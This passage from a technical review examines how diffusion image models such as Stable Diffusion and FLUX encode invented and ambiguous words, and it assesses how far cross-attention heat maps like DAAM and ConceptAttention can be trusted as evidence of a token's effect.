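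White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, averaged the CLIP embeddings of two words and generated 30 images from each average. Both objects appeared in 41.5 per cent of the images, only one in 55.2 per cent and neither in 3.3 per cent. They reported only pairs that had produced both objects, so 41.5 per cent isn't the rate for arbitrary pairs. Results also varied among the reported pairs. "Cat" and "tree" appeared together in 22 of 30 images, and "bear" and "hat" in 5. "Cat" and "dog" gave a hybrid animal. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, found that in SDXL, adding one word's vectors to another's can add an object to the picture, and subtracting them can remove it.

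A vector that matches no real word can therefore still produce a clear picture with elements of its neighbours. The table also suggests why an invented word might be unstable. The first noun appears for 41 per cent of pairs at r = 0.3 and for 95 per cent at r = 0.5. If an invented word's vector lies near such a boundary, a few extra words in the prompt could push it across. That may be why the bugs disappeared when Hilton added "3D render" to the "Contarra" string.

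It is less clear whether the vectors of invented words lie between those of real words. Matsuhira and colleagues also made images for 242 invented words, including "broin", which gave mixtures of "brain" and "bone". With one version of their method, 71 per cent of the words gave blends. But they replaced CLIP's text encoder with one they had trained to place an invented word near real words that sound like it. They also kept only the invented words that landed roughly midway between two nouns. The experiment therefore shows what Stable Diffusion draws from such a position, but not where CLIP would put "broin". Running the 242 words through CLIP's own encoder and listing the nearest real words could answer that.

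### Two meanings in one vector

White and Cotterell added embeddings together to explain why DALL·E 2 draws both an animal and a piece of sports equipment for "bat". They suspected that the vector for "bat" already contains both meanings. They tested this on Stable Diffusion, which has the same type of text encoder but lacks a network that DALL·E 2 places between text and image.

For each ambiguous word, they wrote sets of three similar phrases, such as "a bat in a box", "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker". They took the vector at "bat" from each phrase and calculated one direction for the animal and one for the sports equipment. Then they edited the vector at "bat" in other prompts, removing its component in the plane of these two directions and inserting the sense they wanted. They did the same for "bass", "crane", "glasses", "seal" and "trunk". The images shifted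 towards the chosen sense, even though no other vector in the prompt was changed.

White and Cotterell conclude that CLIP represents an ambiguous word as a sum of its meanings, and that the image model draws both because nothing limits the image to one. The second claim is persuasive, because an image has room for two objects, while a translation program has to output one French word for "bat". The claim about a sum goes further than the evidence. A plain sum of two meanings should have a positive component along both directions, but the ambiguous phrases mostly had negative ones. The experiment does show that changing one word's vector can bring out either sense.

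An invented word may have several associations. The vectors for the "Contarra" string, for example, might make several kinds of animal likely, and the initial noise would determine which one appears.

### Conceptor's "hidden language"

Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, use a similar phrase for something quite different. Their method, Conceptor, rewrites a known concept as a weighted sum of ordinary tokens. It works as follows:

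1. Stable Diffusion generates 100 images of the concept, for example a snake.
2. A small network gives each of the roughly 50,000 tokens on CLIP's list a weight of zero or more, based on the token's vector in the encoder's table.
3. The weighted sum of these vectors takes the place of the concept's name in the prompt.
4. Training adjusts the small network until Stable Diffusion, given this sum, predicts the noise in the snake images well. A penalty concentrates the sum in the 50 tokens with the largest weights, and these form the result.

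A further step removes tokens one at a time to find those that matter for a single image. For one picture of a snake, the tokens that remained were "twisted" and "gecko". A picture of a president mixed features of Barack Obama and Donald Trump. In a picture of a construction crane generated for the word "crane", reducing the weight of "stork" changed the machine's structure, so the bird had influenced its shape even though no bird was visible. This agrees with White and Cotterell's finding that both senses of a word can affect one image.

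Chefer and colleagues tested Conceptor on 188 concepts. They compared its images with the originals using FID, where a lower score means the two sets are more similar. Conceptor scored 9.8, the best alternative scored 18.2, and two sets of original images compared with each other scored 7.1. When they repeated the process with different training images and starting values, 72 to 80 per cent of the ten tokens with the largest weights recurred. In a user study, participants preferred Conceptor's description of the images to those from two other methods in 70 per cent of 160 responses.

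The sums are therefore fairly stable recipes for reproducing Stable Diffusion's images. The encoder may not compute these sums when it receives the word "snake", since a different recipe might work as well. A token's effect also depends on the tokens it is combined with. "Link" by itself produces a video game character, but in the sum for "bridge" it adds a solid span between the two sides.

Conceptor starts from a known concept, and its "hidden language" consists of ordinary tokens. Daras and Dimakis instead started from an unknown string and conjectured that its vector lies close to that of "bird". Conceptor doesn't test that conjecture, because all 188 of its concepts were real words or phrases. But it does show that a familiar word can depend on tokens that its definition wouldn't suggest, which makes odd associations for an invented word less surprising.

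### How information moves between tokens

An invented word is usually split into several tokens, so its meaning, if it has one, could be in any of them or spread across them all. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) examined this for real words in *Follow the Flow*. They encoded a whole prompt, kept the vectors of the tokens under study, and replaced all the others with vectors from a prompt made only of padding. They then generated images from the result and had a vision-language model judge whether the word's meaning appeared in the images.

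Most of their figures are for FLUX, whose main text encoder is T5, a Google language model in which each token's vector can draw on the text before and after it. For 89 per cent of words and fixed expressions, at least one token was enough on its own to produce an image of the thing named. T5's tokenizer splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the vector at "lic" produced a pelican. When they removed the tokens that failed this test, about 99 per cent of the images that had matched the prompt still matched it.

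This complicates the word-piece account. "Lic" has no obvious connection with pelicans, so the encoder must have combined the three pieces and stored the result at the middle one. It can evidently do more than average the pieces' separate associations when the sequence is familiar. For an unfamiliar sequence, it might produce an average, or a representation close to that of a similar real word. Kaplan and colleagues can't say which, because they left out prompts with misspellings and rare words.

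In SDXL Turbo, which uses CLIP, by contrast, 55 per cent of words and expressions had no token that was sufficient by itself. Where one existed, it was usually the last, which fits CLIP's left-to-right encoding. The method may account for part of the 55 per cent, because it also replaces the end markers that these models depend on.

Information also passes between words. Kaplan and colleagues encoded each word or expression both within its prompt and alone, and checked whether something else from the prompt appeared only in the first case. In FLUX this happened for 10.7 per cent of 15,950 pairs. In "a pool by a table", for example, the vector at "pool" produced a pool table. Some of this exchange is normal, as when "old" affects "man", and leaving out such pairs reduced the figure to 6.5 per cent. In SDXL, Hu and colleagues used the prompt "a cat wearing sunglasses and a dog wearing a hat"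 and generated images from the vector at "dog" alone, and the dog often wore sunglasses.

These tests help answer whether mixed-up meanings arise in the text encoder or during generation, which Rassin and colleagues left open. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts in which FLUX drew the wrong sense of a word despite clear context, such as baseball bats for "bats fly around a baseball stadium". In 93 per cent of cases, the word's own vectors already gave the wrong sense. When they replaced those vectors with ones encoded without the misleading context, the error rate in FLUX-schnell fell from 94 to 14 per cent. For these prompts, most of the errors arise in the encoder.

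Other failures occur after the text encoder. When FLUX left something out of a picture, Kaplan and colleagues had T5 turn the encoder's vectors back into words, and the description was right in 67 per cent of cases. For "tuba", which FLUX had failed to draw, T5 described a musical instrument played by blowing. A picture is therefore an imperfect guide to what the encoder's vectors contain, including when the prompt is an invented word.

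### What the end markers carry

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, much of a prompt's content reaches the image network through the end markers. Yi and colleagues replaced the vectors of either the words or the end markers with zeros or random noise, then compared the resulting images with the prompt and with the original images. They scored each image's agreement with the prompt using a model that answers questions about the image, such as "a blue bird?"

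| What they replaced | Agreement with prompt | Similarity to original images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Words, with zeros | 0.747 | 0.889 |
| Words, with noise | 0.767 | 0.879 |
| End markers, with zeros | 0.539 | 0.673 |
| End markers, with noise | 0.361 | 0.604 |

Removing the words damaged the images much less than removing the end markers did. One reason is that the end markers can draw on the entire prompt, and another is that there are so many of them. When Yi and colleagues repeated the words of a prompt to leave less room for end markers, the words gained influence. The first few end markers also seemed to matter more than later ones. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar pattern in SDXL Turbo, where images made from the end marker alone matched the prompt in 62 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for the full prompt.

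Matsuhira and colleagues suggest that the start and end markers largely determine which concepts blend. The start marker is unlikely to do this, since its vector is the same for every prompt. Yi and colleagues tested this by filling all 77 positions with that vector, and nothing from the prompt appeared in the images. If "apoploe" splits into three tokens, a prompt with only that word has 73 end markers after them. Most of the information the encoder derives from the word may reach the image network through those 73 positions.

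This affects how to interpret a heat map for a single token. The vector at "dog" may contain information about the cat's sunglasses, and much of the information about the dog may be in the end markers. When Yi and colleagues swapped end markers between prompts, the attention map for "chair" took the shape of the object in the prompt that had supplied the end markers, and no chair appeared.

They also swapped the end markers' keys, which set the attention weights, separately from their values, which hold the content. When they swapped only the keys, the images still followed the prompt that supplied the words, scoring 0.713 for agreement with it and 0.238 with the other prompt. When they swapped only the values, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.372 and 0.398. A heat map for the last piece of an invented word would show where the image network used that position, but the vector there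 could hold content from any earlier part of the prompt.

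## Cross-attention heat maps in U-Net models

If an invented word makes Stable Diffusion draw a bird, researchers can make a cross-attention heat map for the word and check whether it highlights the bird. A match suggests that the word produced the bird, but the strength of this evidence depends on how they built the map and what they have compared it with.

The idea that attention marks a word's place in a picture comes from image editing. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) builds on the observation that a picture's layout depends on its cross-attention maps. The method stores the attention weights from one picture and reuses them while generating a second from an altered prompt, so the second picture has new content in the old layout. Reusing only the weights for "butterfly", for example, preserves the butterfly while its surroundings change. *Attention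 in Diffusion Model* (2025), a survey, describes two further edits. One adds a phrase to the prompt and inserts maps for the new tokens among the old ones. The other multiplies one token's map by a number to strengthen or weaken that token. Another survey, *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), states that the maps determine where things go and the value vectors supply the content.

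### How DAAM builds a map

Tang and colleagues wanted a single map for each word, showing which parts of the image it influenced most. They considered two standard approaches. One calculates how a tiny change in the input would change the output, but this needs a separate backward pass through the network for every pixel. The other alters the input slightly and compares the images, but in their trials even minor alterations gave very different images. They therefore used the attention weights, which the network computes anyway. Their method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), has four steps:

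1. Record the weight that each image position gives to the token, in every cross-attention layer, every head and every denoising step.
2. Enlarge all these small maps to the size of the image, filling in the new pixels smoothly.
3. Add the enlarged maps together, pixel by pixel.
4. To get a yes-or-no mask, keep the pixels whose sum reaches a chosen fraction of the largest sum in the same map.

In symbols, the map for token k is

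D_k[x, y] = Σ F_k[x, y]

where F_k is one enlarged map and the sum runs over all layers, heads and steps. A pixel belongs to the mask if D_k[x, y] ≥ τ · max(D_k), where τ is the chosen fraction.

A small example uses an image of 2 × 2 pixels, a prompt with two tokens, "hat" and "monkey", and a network with one layer and one head, run for two denoising steps. The layer already works at image size, so step 2 of the procedure changes nothing.

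| Pixel | "hat", step 1 | "hat", step 2 | "hat", sum | "monkey", step 1 | "monkey", step 2 | "monkey", sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Top right | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Bottom left | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Bottom right | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Both maps have a maximum of 1.6, so with τ = 0.4 the cut-off is 0.64. The mask for "hat" covers the top two pixels, and the mask for "monkey" covers the bottom two and the top right. If a person outlines the monkey as only the bottom two pixels, the mask and the outline share two pixels and together cover three. Their overlap score, intersection over union, is 2/3, or about 67 per cent.

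At each step, the two weights for a pixel add up to 1. *Attention Frequency Modulation* (2026) points out that the maps of all tokens therefore sum to the same value everywhere. A token can lose weight at a pixel just because another token's score rose. *FairQueue* (2024), which used DAAM-style maps to study learned tokens that aren't words, notes that a token's map depends on the rest of the prompt. An invented word may therefore have a different map when it is the whole prompt than when it appears next to "bird".

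### Checking the maps against outlines and human judgement

Tang and colleagues tested DAAM on the base version of Stable Diffusion 2.0. They generated 100 images from captions in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. For another 100 images, they swapped nouns at random among the captions to create scenes that were probably absent from the training data. Two people outlined by hand each object in the images that the prompt named with a countable noun. The table gives the average percentage overlap with these outlines, first for nouns among the 80 object types that COCO labels and then for all nouns.

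| Method | Realistic, 80 types | Realistic, all nouns | Swapped, 80 types | Swapped, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former, trained on COCO's outlines | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |
| CLIPSeg, trained on outlines for free-form phrases | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| STEGO, trained without outlines | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| Marking the whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.4 | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |

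DAAM did better than the methods trained without outlines, probably because only DAAM has the prompt, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Stable Diffusion wasn't trained to outline objects, so these scores are good evidence that attention to a noun concentrates on the object it names. But the test covers only objects that the model drew, so it doesn't show what the map looks like for a noun that the model left out.

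For other kinds of words, which had no clear region to outline, Tang and colleagues asked people to judge the maps. They sampled 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech, for a total of 2,800 word-prompt pairs, and three raters scored how well each map reflected its word. They dropped a pair if any rater found the word too abstract, as with "the", and only six parts of speech had enough ratings left. Maps for nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives averaged about "good", while those for numerals and adverbs were closer to "fair". Tang and colleagues concede that different maps may explain the same word, so the map for "quickly" might also explain "running", and say they were testing plausibility.

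They also describe DAAM as resilient to nonsensical text, because it did nearly as well on the swapped captions. Those captions described nonsensical scenes using ordinary words. Neither test extends easily to invented words, because people would have to decide what a snudgeoid is before they could outline one in a picture or rate how well a map reflects it.

### Similar nouns and spreading adjectives

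DAAM's most useful findings come from comparing the maps for two words in the same image. Across 1,000 COCO prompts, the masks for two unrelated words overlapped by 47.5 per cent on average, compared with 66.6 per cent for two words that referred to the same thing. Because even unrelated words overlap this much, it would not be unusual for the mask for an invented word to overlap with the mask for "bird" by half.

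Tang and colleagues then wrote 1,000 prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra". Half paired things of the same kind, and the rest paired unlike things, such as a cake and a bus. Stable Diffusion generated both objects for 52 per cent of the similar pairs and 61 per cent of the unlike pairs. The masks overlapped by 46.7 per cent for similar pairs and 22.9 per cent for unlike pairs. Both objects appeared less often when the masks overlapped more. When the overlap was 60 per cent or more, both appeared in 9.8 to 36 per cent of images, depending on the kind of pair. When it was 40 per cent or less, they appeared in 71.7 to 77.5 per cent.

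*Text Embedding is Not All You Need* (2024) suggests that the overlap comes from similar text embeddings. Similar embeddings give similar keys in the attention formula, so the words generally have similar attention maps, most strongly in the early denoising steps. But the failure to draw one of the objects may itself cause part of the overlap. If the model draws only a zebra, the map for "giraffe" may highlight the zebra because the image contains no giraffe.

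This could mislead someone studying an invented word. If the word's embedding is close to that of "bird", its map should resemble the map for "bird" when both words are in the prompt. That would be some evidence for a shared representation in the text encoder, although comparing the two embeddings directly would be simpler. It wouldn't show that the invented word can produce a bird when "bird" isn't in the prompt.

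An adjective's heat map spreads further than that of the noun it describes. On average, 78 per cent of a noun's mask lay inside its adjective's mask, but only 62 per cent of the adjective's mask lay inside the noun's. To check whether this spread has visible effects, Tang and colleagues took the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", fixed the layout with the Prompt-to-Prompt technique and replaced only the word "rusty". The shed turned grey with "metallic" and wooden with "wooden". Similarly, describing a ball as "bumpy", "smooth" or "spiky" changed the ground it rolled on, and the colour given to a car affected the street around it.

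These three cases come closer to testing cause and effect than anything else in the paper, because the researchers changed a word and saw the picture change where that word's map was bright. But the effect may not have come through the adjective's own position. In the text encoder, a word's vector also depends on the words before it, so replacing "rusty" also changes the vectors at "shovel" and "shed". The shed may have turned grey because the vector at "shed" changed.

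### Maps for things that aren't there

DAAM measures each token against its own maximum, so even a token with almost no attention gets a mask. If the four sums for "monkey" in the tiny example were divided by 100, with the start marker taking up the difference, they would be 0.004, 0.008, 0.016 and 0.016. The cut-off would be 0.0064, and the mask would cover the same three pixels as before. Coloured heat maps have the same problem when researchers scale each one separately, so the map for an invented word with no influence could look as bright as the map for "monkey". Tang and colleagues scaled their maps this way in a figure that includes a comma, and they note in the caption that the comma's attention is weak in absolute terms.

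One remedy is to put all the maps on one scale, as *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) does for maps of the same word under different conditions. For an invented word, the comparison should include a comma and a few random strings as well as "bird".

Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) make a well-known objection in *Attend-and-Excite*: cross-attention maps can be "misleading and inaccurate" as explanations when the model leaves out something in the prompt. Stable Diffusion sometimes draws only one of the two things a prompt asks for. In their example, the image shows a cat but no frog. The map for "cat" falls on the cat, while the map for "frog" highlights parts of the picture unrelated to frogs.

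*Text-image Alignment for Diffusion-based Perception* (2023) proposes that the model matches each token to the closest thing in the image, because its training images always came with captions that described them. To test this, the researchers gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 a picture and the names of objects, including some that weren't in the picture. They then pasted in a bottle, a cat and a horse from other photographs, and found that the maps were stronger on the correct object. If this is right, an invented word's map might highlight a bird because the bird is the closest match available, even if another word caused it to appear.

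A word's map can also cover parts of the image that the prompt doesn't describe. In an example from *Expressive Text-to-Image Generation with Rich Text* (2023), the map for "shirt" spreads into the background because the prompt doesn't mention a background. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because some of the stray regions have high values. When the researchers recoloured the shirt using this map, the colour bled into the background.

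Tokens with no dictionary meaning can have structured maps too. *VT-DUDA* (2026) made heat maps for ten tokens that stand for visual information instead of words, and each had its own uneven pattern. The researchers took this as a sign that the model wasn't ignoring the tokens, but declined to conclude that each one stood for a nameable part of the image. *Seg4Diff* reports that in a diffusion transformer, even padding tokens attend to distinct regions when there is no prompt. A clear shape in the map for "apoploe" could likewise show that the model used that position, but it wouldn't show that the word means bird.

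### Attention weight and actual effect

A token's influence at an image position depends on both its attention weight and its value vector. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2. The second token's contribution is more than twice as large, but a heat map would show the first token as nine times brighter.

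*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) found this pattern in BERT, a language model. Separator markers and punctuation had very large attention weights, but they generally contributed little once the researchers included the lengths of the vectors. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) applies the same principle to image generation, multiplying a token's attention weights by the squared length of its value vector. This correction would improve a heat map, but it measures only the size of each contribution, and two large contributions can still cancel if they point in opposite directions.

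In Stable Diffusion 1.5, as described earlier, the start marker receives more than 0.9 of the attention weight but carries no information from the prompt. *Guiding Diffusion Models with Semantically Degraded Conditions* (2026) added up each token's attention across the image for the prompt "A man is cooking, Minecraft Style" and found that most of the highest scores went to padding tokens, ahead of "man", "cooking" and "Minecraft". The paper concluded that cross-attention was unsuitable for measuring a token's importance. That may be too harsh for models whose padding carries much of the prompt's information, since a high score for padding could be correct in those models.

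A more direct way to measure a token's effect is to remove its vector and see how the image changes. Yi and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that the end markers affected the image much more than the words did. Yet when they swapped end markers between prompts, the maps for both the words and the end markers resembled the shapes in the final image. A map in the shape of a bird may therefore be weak evidence of which token caused the bird.

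In *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, Kim and No (2026) ran similar tests on 458 prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces a picture from its training data. They replaced some of the vectors with zeros and compared the new image with the original one, using a copy-detection similarity score on which anything above 0.5 counts as a copy.

| Vectors replaced with zeros | Similarity to original image |
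|---|---|
| The words | 0.42 |
| The first end marker | 0.95 |
| The padding after it | 0.07 |
| The first end marker and the padding | 0.04 |

The result in the second row conflicts most clearly with the attention maps. In maps from the last denoising step, the first end marker and the padding positions next to it are bright, yet removing the end marker changed almost nothing. The padding in this model consists of near-copies of the end marker, so the same information was still available. Removing one token can therefore understate its importance if other tokens carry the same content. Similarly, removing an invented word's own vectors might leave the bird intact because the end markers also contain information from the word.

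Kim and No distinguish between changing a word before the text encoder runs and changing its vector afterwards. Earlier studies found that altering certain words in a memorised prompt changes the image a great deal. Kim and No don't dispute this, but argue that by the time the image network runs, most of the word's influence has moved to the end markers. Someone testing an invented word should therefore make both changes. If deleting the word from the prompt removes the bird but zeroing its vectors after encoding doesn't, the word affects the image, but its heat map is a poor record of how.

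Memorised prompts are unusual, so these figures may not apply to ordinary ones. The role of padding also varies by model. Kim and No report that Stable Diffusion 2.1 pads with a neutral token, an exclamation mark, instead of the end marker. *Padding Tone* found that in SDXL, images remain consistent without padding and only the words and the end marker attend significantly to the main areas of the image. Tang and colleagues validated DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2.0, where a word's map probably leaves out less of what the prompt contributes than in versions 1.4 and 1.5.

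None of these tests removed one word at a time. A closer check on heat maps would remove each of several hundred words in turn and measure whether the image changes most where the removed word's map is brightest. The reverse test keeps one token and removes the rest. In the "pelican" example from Kaplan and colleagues, only one of the word's three tokens produced the bird, though all three would have an attention map.

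### Evidence that attention affects the image

Despite these objections, attention weights do affect the image, since Prompt-to-Prompt can strengthen or weaken an object by changing the weights on its token. *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) studied 300 prompts in which one concept crowds out another. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the dominant concept's token received the most attention in 253 of these prompts (84 per cent), and attention was already sharply concentrated at the first denoising step. The association is strong, but the prompts were chosen because one concept dominates.

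*Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* compared maps with the effect of adding a word. The researchers added a concept to the prompt partway through generation in SDXL and recorded how often it appeared in the image. The concept's maps were often clearer and more concentrated when it was added at steps where this usually made it appear, and weaker or less coherent at steps where this usually failed. The researchers compared the maps only by eye, but the result links the strength of a map to whether the word had an effect.

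Chefer and colleagues also use attention to fix the missing frog. At each of the first 25 of 50 denoising steps, their method ignores the start marker, recalculates the weights over the remaining tokens, and finds the subject with the lowest peak weight. It then adjusts the picture in progress to raise that peak. At three of these steps, it repeats the adjustment until every subject's peak reaches a minimum, which is 0.05 at the first, 0.5 at the second and 0.8 at the third. In a study with 65 participants, answers for prompts with two animals favoured these images 90.7 per cent of the time, those from unmodified Stable Diffusion 2.3 per cent of the time, and those from one competing method the rest of the time.

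Chefer and colleagues say that the maps become faithful explanations once both animals appear. This is useful for "frog", because anyone can check whether the picture contains one. It is less useful for an invented word, because the tester would need to know what the word means before deciding whether its map is faithful. The result also does not show that attention alone produces the frog. The method changes the picture in progress, and it may raise attention to "frog" by making part of the picture more frog-like.

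If a token's peak stays low during the early steps, the object it names usually doesn't appear. We may therefore learn more about an invented word from the height of the peak, which scaling hides, than from the shape of the map.

### Choosing heads and steps

DAAM gives all attention heads equal weight when it adds up their maps, although some heads respond more to certain concepts. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) used only the heads most relevant to a concept. To find them, they generated random images and checked which of 34 concepts, each represented by ten words, attracted the most attention in each head. They selected the 30 of Stable Diffusion 1.4's 128 heads that responded most to animals.

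Park and colleagues tested this on 100 images, ten each of ten animals, using outlines from a segmentation program. At a threshold of 0.4, the 30 selected heads scored 0.7765 for overlap, compared with 0.7540 for DAAM and 0.6172 for the 30 least relevant heads. The gap between the most and least relevant heads is convincing, but the gain over DAAM is small and depends on the number of heads. At the same threshold, 20 heads scored 0.7001 and 40 scored 0.7412, both lower than DAAM. Park and colleagues chose 30 because it did best on the same 100 images, so the advantage may shrink on new ones.

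Their example with an ambiguous word is more relevant to invented words. For "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The map for "mouse" from all heads covered both. The map from the animal heads covered only the animal, and the map from the electronics heads covered only the device. One could make the same pair of maps for an invented word that sometimes gives bugs and sometimes gives other things. This test would need a control, because the animal heads might highlight an animal for any token in the prompt, including a comma.

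Adding up attention over all the denoising steps hides changes over time. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, built a tool that shows DAAM maps step by step. They ran 60 prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the same 16 seeds for each prompt and 30 steps per image. For each token, they measured how much its map changed from one step to the next and calculated the map's entropy, which is higher when attention is more spread out. The maps changed most in the early steps and then settled. For "a red apple on a wooden table", attention for "apple" in the late maps was concentrated on the fruit, while attention for "table" was spread over the surface around it.

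The tool divides generation into four phases, but Xiao and Legrady chose that number for consistency in the display and don't claim that it reflects real stages in the model. In a pilot study, ratings from eight people were mostly positive. Xiao and Legrady warn that users may mistake the maps for proof of cause and effect.

Step-by-step maps could show whether an invented word's attention concentrates in one place before the bird takes shape or only afterwards. If it concentrates afterwards, it is more likely to be a response to the image than a cause of it. Early concentration would be harder to dismiss as a response, provided that the attention is also strong. Entropy can't measure that strength, because Xiao and Legrady rescale every map to the same total before calculating it, so dividing a token's attention by a hundred would leave its entropy curve unchanged.

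## Attention maps in diffusion transformers

In a U-Net, the text vector for "apoploe" stays the same throughout generation, so DAAM can add up the word's maps to measure attention to that one vector. But in a diffusion transformer such as FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3, each block updates the text vectors. By layer 15, the position that started as "apoploe" may hold information about the bird forming in the picture.

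One can still add up the attention weights from image positions to a word's position, as DAAM does. But the sum would mix attention to the text encoder's output for that word with attention to whatever the position holds in later layers. A bright patch over a bird in a late layer's map might only mean that the word's position has picked up information from the image positions showing the bird.

The picture may also leave out something that the text vectors contain, as when FLUX failed to draw the tuba. In *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2025) observed that a base model draws "A child riding a swing" correctly but struggles with "A carrot riding a swing". When they pushed the text vectors further apart before each block, without retraining, more of these rare combinations appeared. They used familiar words throughout, so their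 result doesn't show that an invented word has hidden content.

### ConceptAttention

A raw attention map exists only for tokens in the prompt. To get one for "bird", a researcher would have to add "bird" to the prompt, which would change the picture. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, avoid this with extra tokens that read from the image without altering it:

1. The user lists some one-token concepts, such as "bird", "sky" and "grass", and FLUX's T5 encoder turns each into a vector.
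2. At each attention layer, the method computes a query, key and value for every concept, using the matrices that FLUX already has for prompt tokens. This requires no training.
3. Each concept token takes in information from the image tokens and the other concept tokens. The image and prompt tokens ignore the concept tokens, so the picture stays the same.
4. The rest of the layer updates the concept vectors as it would update a prompt token, and they go on to the next layer.
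5. To make the maps, the method compares the attention output at each image position with the attention output for each concept, then averages the results over several layers.

In symbols, the maps at one layer are

softmax(o_x · o_cᵀ)

where o_x holds the attention outputs at the image positions and o_c those for the concepts. A raw attention map compares queries with keys, which determine where a position gets its information. The outputs are the information it received, so an image position matches "bird" here if the two have gathered similar content.

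Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on photographs in which people had outlined the object by hand. They added noise to each photograph, ran it through FLUX-schnell, and supplied the object's name and some background words. The table gives the average percentage overlap between the maps and the outlines.

| Method | Model | ImageNet, mostly one object | Pascal VOC, one type of object | Pascal VOC, several types |
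|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | not reported |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Raw cross-attention | FLUX | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention | FLUX | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

The DAAM rows come from other models, so differences from those rows could be due to either the method or the network. The two FLUX rows share a network, so the gap between them reflects the method. That gap is large, especially for images with several types of object. Part of it may come from the choice of raw map. Helbling and colleagues' formula uses the text token's query and the image positions' keys, the reverse of DAAM. *Seg4Diff* reports that maps computed from text queries and image keys tend to cover only part of an object in Stable Diffusion 3, although that comparison was by eye.

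ConceptAttention shows where a bird is in the image, but not which word caused it to appear. The user supplies "bird" as a concept token, which has no influence on the picture. If "apoploe" made FLUX draw a bird, the map for "bird" should highlight it, but the map should also highlight a bird that came from another word or from the padding. The method could still help by outlining the bird without adding "bird" to the prompt. A researcher could then check how much of the invented word's attention falls inside the outline.

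The choice of names affects the maps, because the softmax makes the concepts' shares at each position add up to 1. Suppose the scores at one position are 3 for "bird", 1 for "sky" and 0 for "grass". The shares are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the user leaves "bird" off the list, the share for "sky" at that position rises to about 0.73. A picture of a bug might also give a convincing map for "bird" if no other animal is on the list.

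A researcher could also add the invented word to the list and see whether it matches birds in photographs. This would test more directly whether the word and "bird" share a representation. But Helbling and colleagues used only one-token concepts, so the method would need adapting for a word that splits into several tokens. The test would also need random strings as controls, because any concept token takes in information from the image and might match the main object as a result.

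### Layers that carry the prompt into the image

DAAM gives every layer equal weight, but in a diffusion transformer much of the linking between text and image seems to happen in a few layers. *Seg4Diff* looked for these layers in Stable Diffusion 3 and found that the text tokens' value vectors were unusually long in layer 9, which suggests that text has a strong influence there.

To test this, the researchers blurred the attention weights in one layer at a time, replacing an image position's weight on each token with roughly the average over five neighbouring tokens. The position still gave the same total weight to the text, but that weight was less focused on individual words. Blurring layer 9 produced images unrelated to the prompt, while blurring other layers mostly preserved the content, with only minor damage. The researchers found a similar pattern at layer 9 in Stable Diffusion 3.5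 and at layers 12 and 17 in FLUX.

These layers are therefore a sensible place to start when studying an invented word. But the blur disturbed attention to every word at once, so the experiment can't show which token produced a given object. Testing that would require disturbing attention to the invented word alone and checking whether the bird disappears. The 50 prompts included the obscure word "Artophagous" and misspellings such as "Rbefraigerator", but the researchers don't analyse these separately.

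Layer 9 also gives good outlines. *Seg4Diff* reports an overlap of 89.2 per cent on one version of Pascal VOC and 62.0 per cent on COCO's objects, using only this layer's attention weights. The prompt for each photograph listed only objects that were in it, for example "car mountain sky water", so the scores don't show what happens with a word that has no counterpart in the picture.

The attention maps of padding tokens also give usable outlines. Without a prompt, the maps of different padding tokens highlight different objects or parts of objects. The researchers merged similar maps and matched the resulting masks to human outlines. The overlap was 54.9 per cent on Pascal VOC and 49.7 per cent on a version of COCO with 27 categories. DiffCut, a method designed for this task, scored 62.0 and 46.1 per cent.

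The maps for padding in the same picture would therefore be a useful control for a bird-shaped map for "apoploe". In this experiment, the researchers switched off Stable Diffusion 3's T5 encoder to save memory and used only its CLIP encoders, so the shapes might differ with T5.

### Padding in FLUX and SDXL

A padding token can attend to a region, or receive attention from it, without affecting the image. *Padding Tone* tests whether padding does affect the image. The researchers ran FLUX side by side on a full prompt and a prompt made only of padding. Before every attention block, at every denoising step, they kept either the words or the padding from the full prompt and replaced everything else with vectors from the padding-only run. They used CLIP to compare the new images with the original images and with the prompt.

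| What they kept from the full prompt | Similarity to original image | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| The words | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| All the padding | 0.72 | 0.22 |
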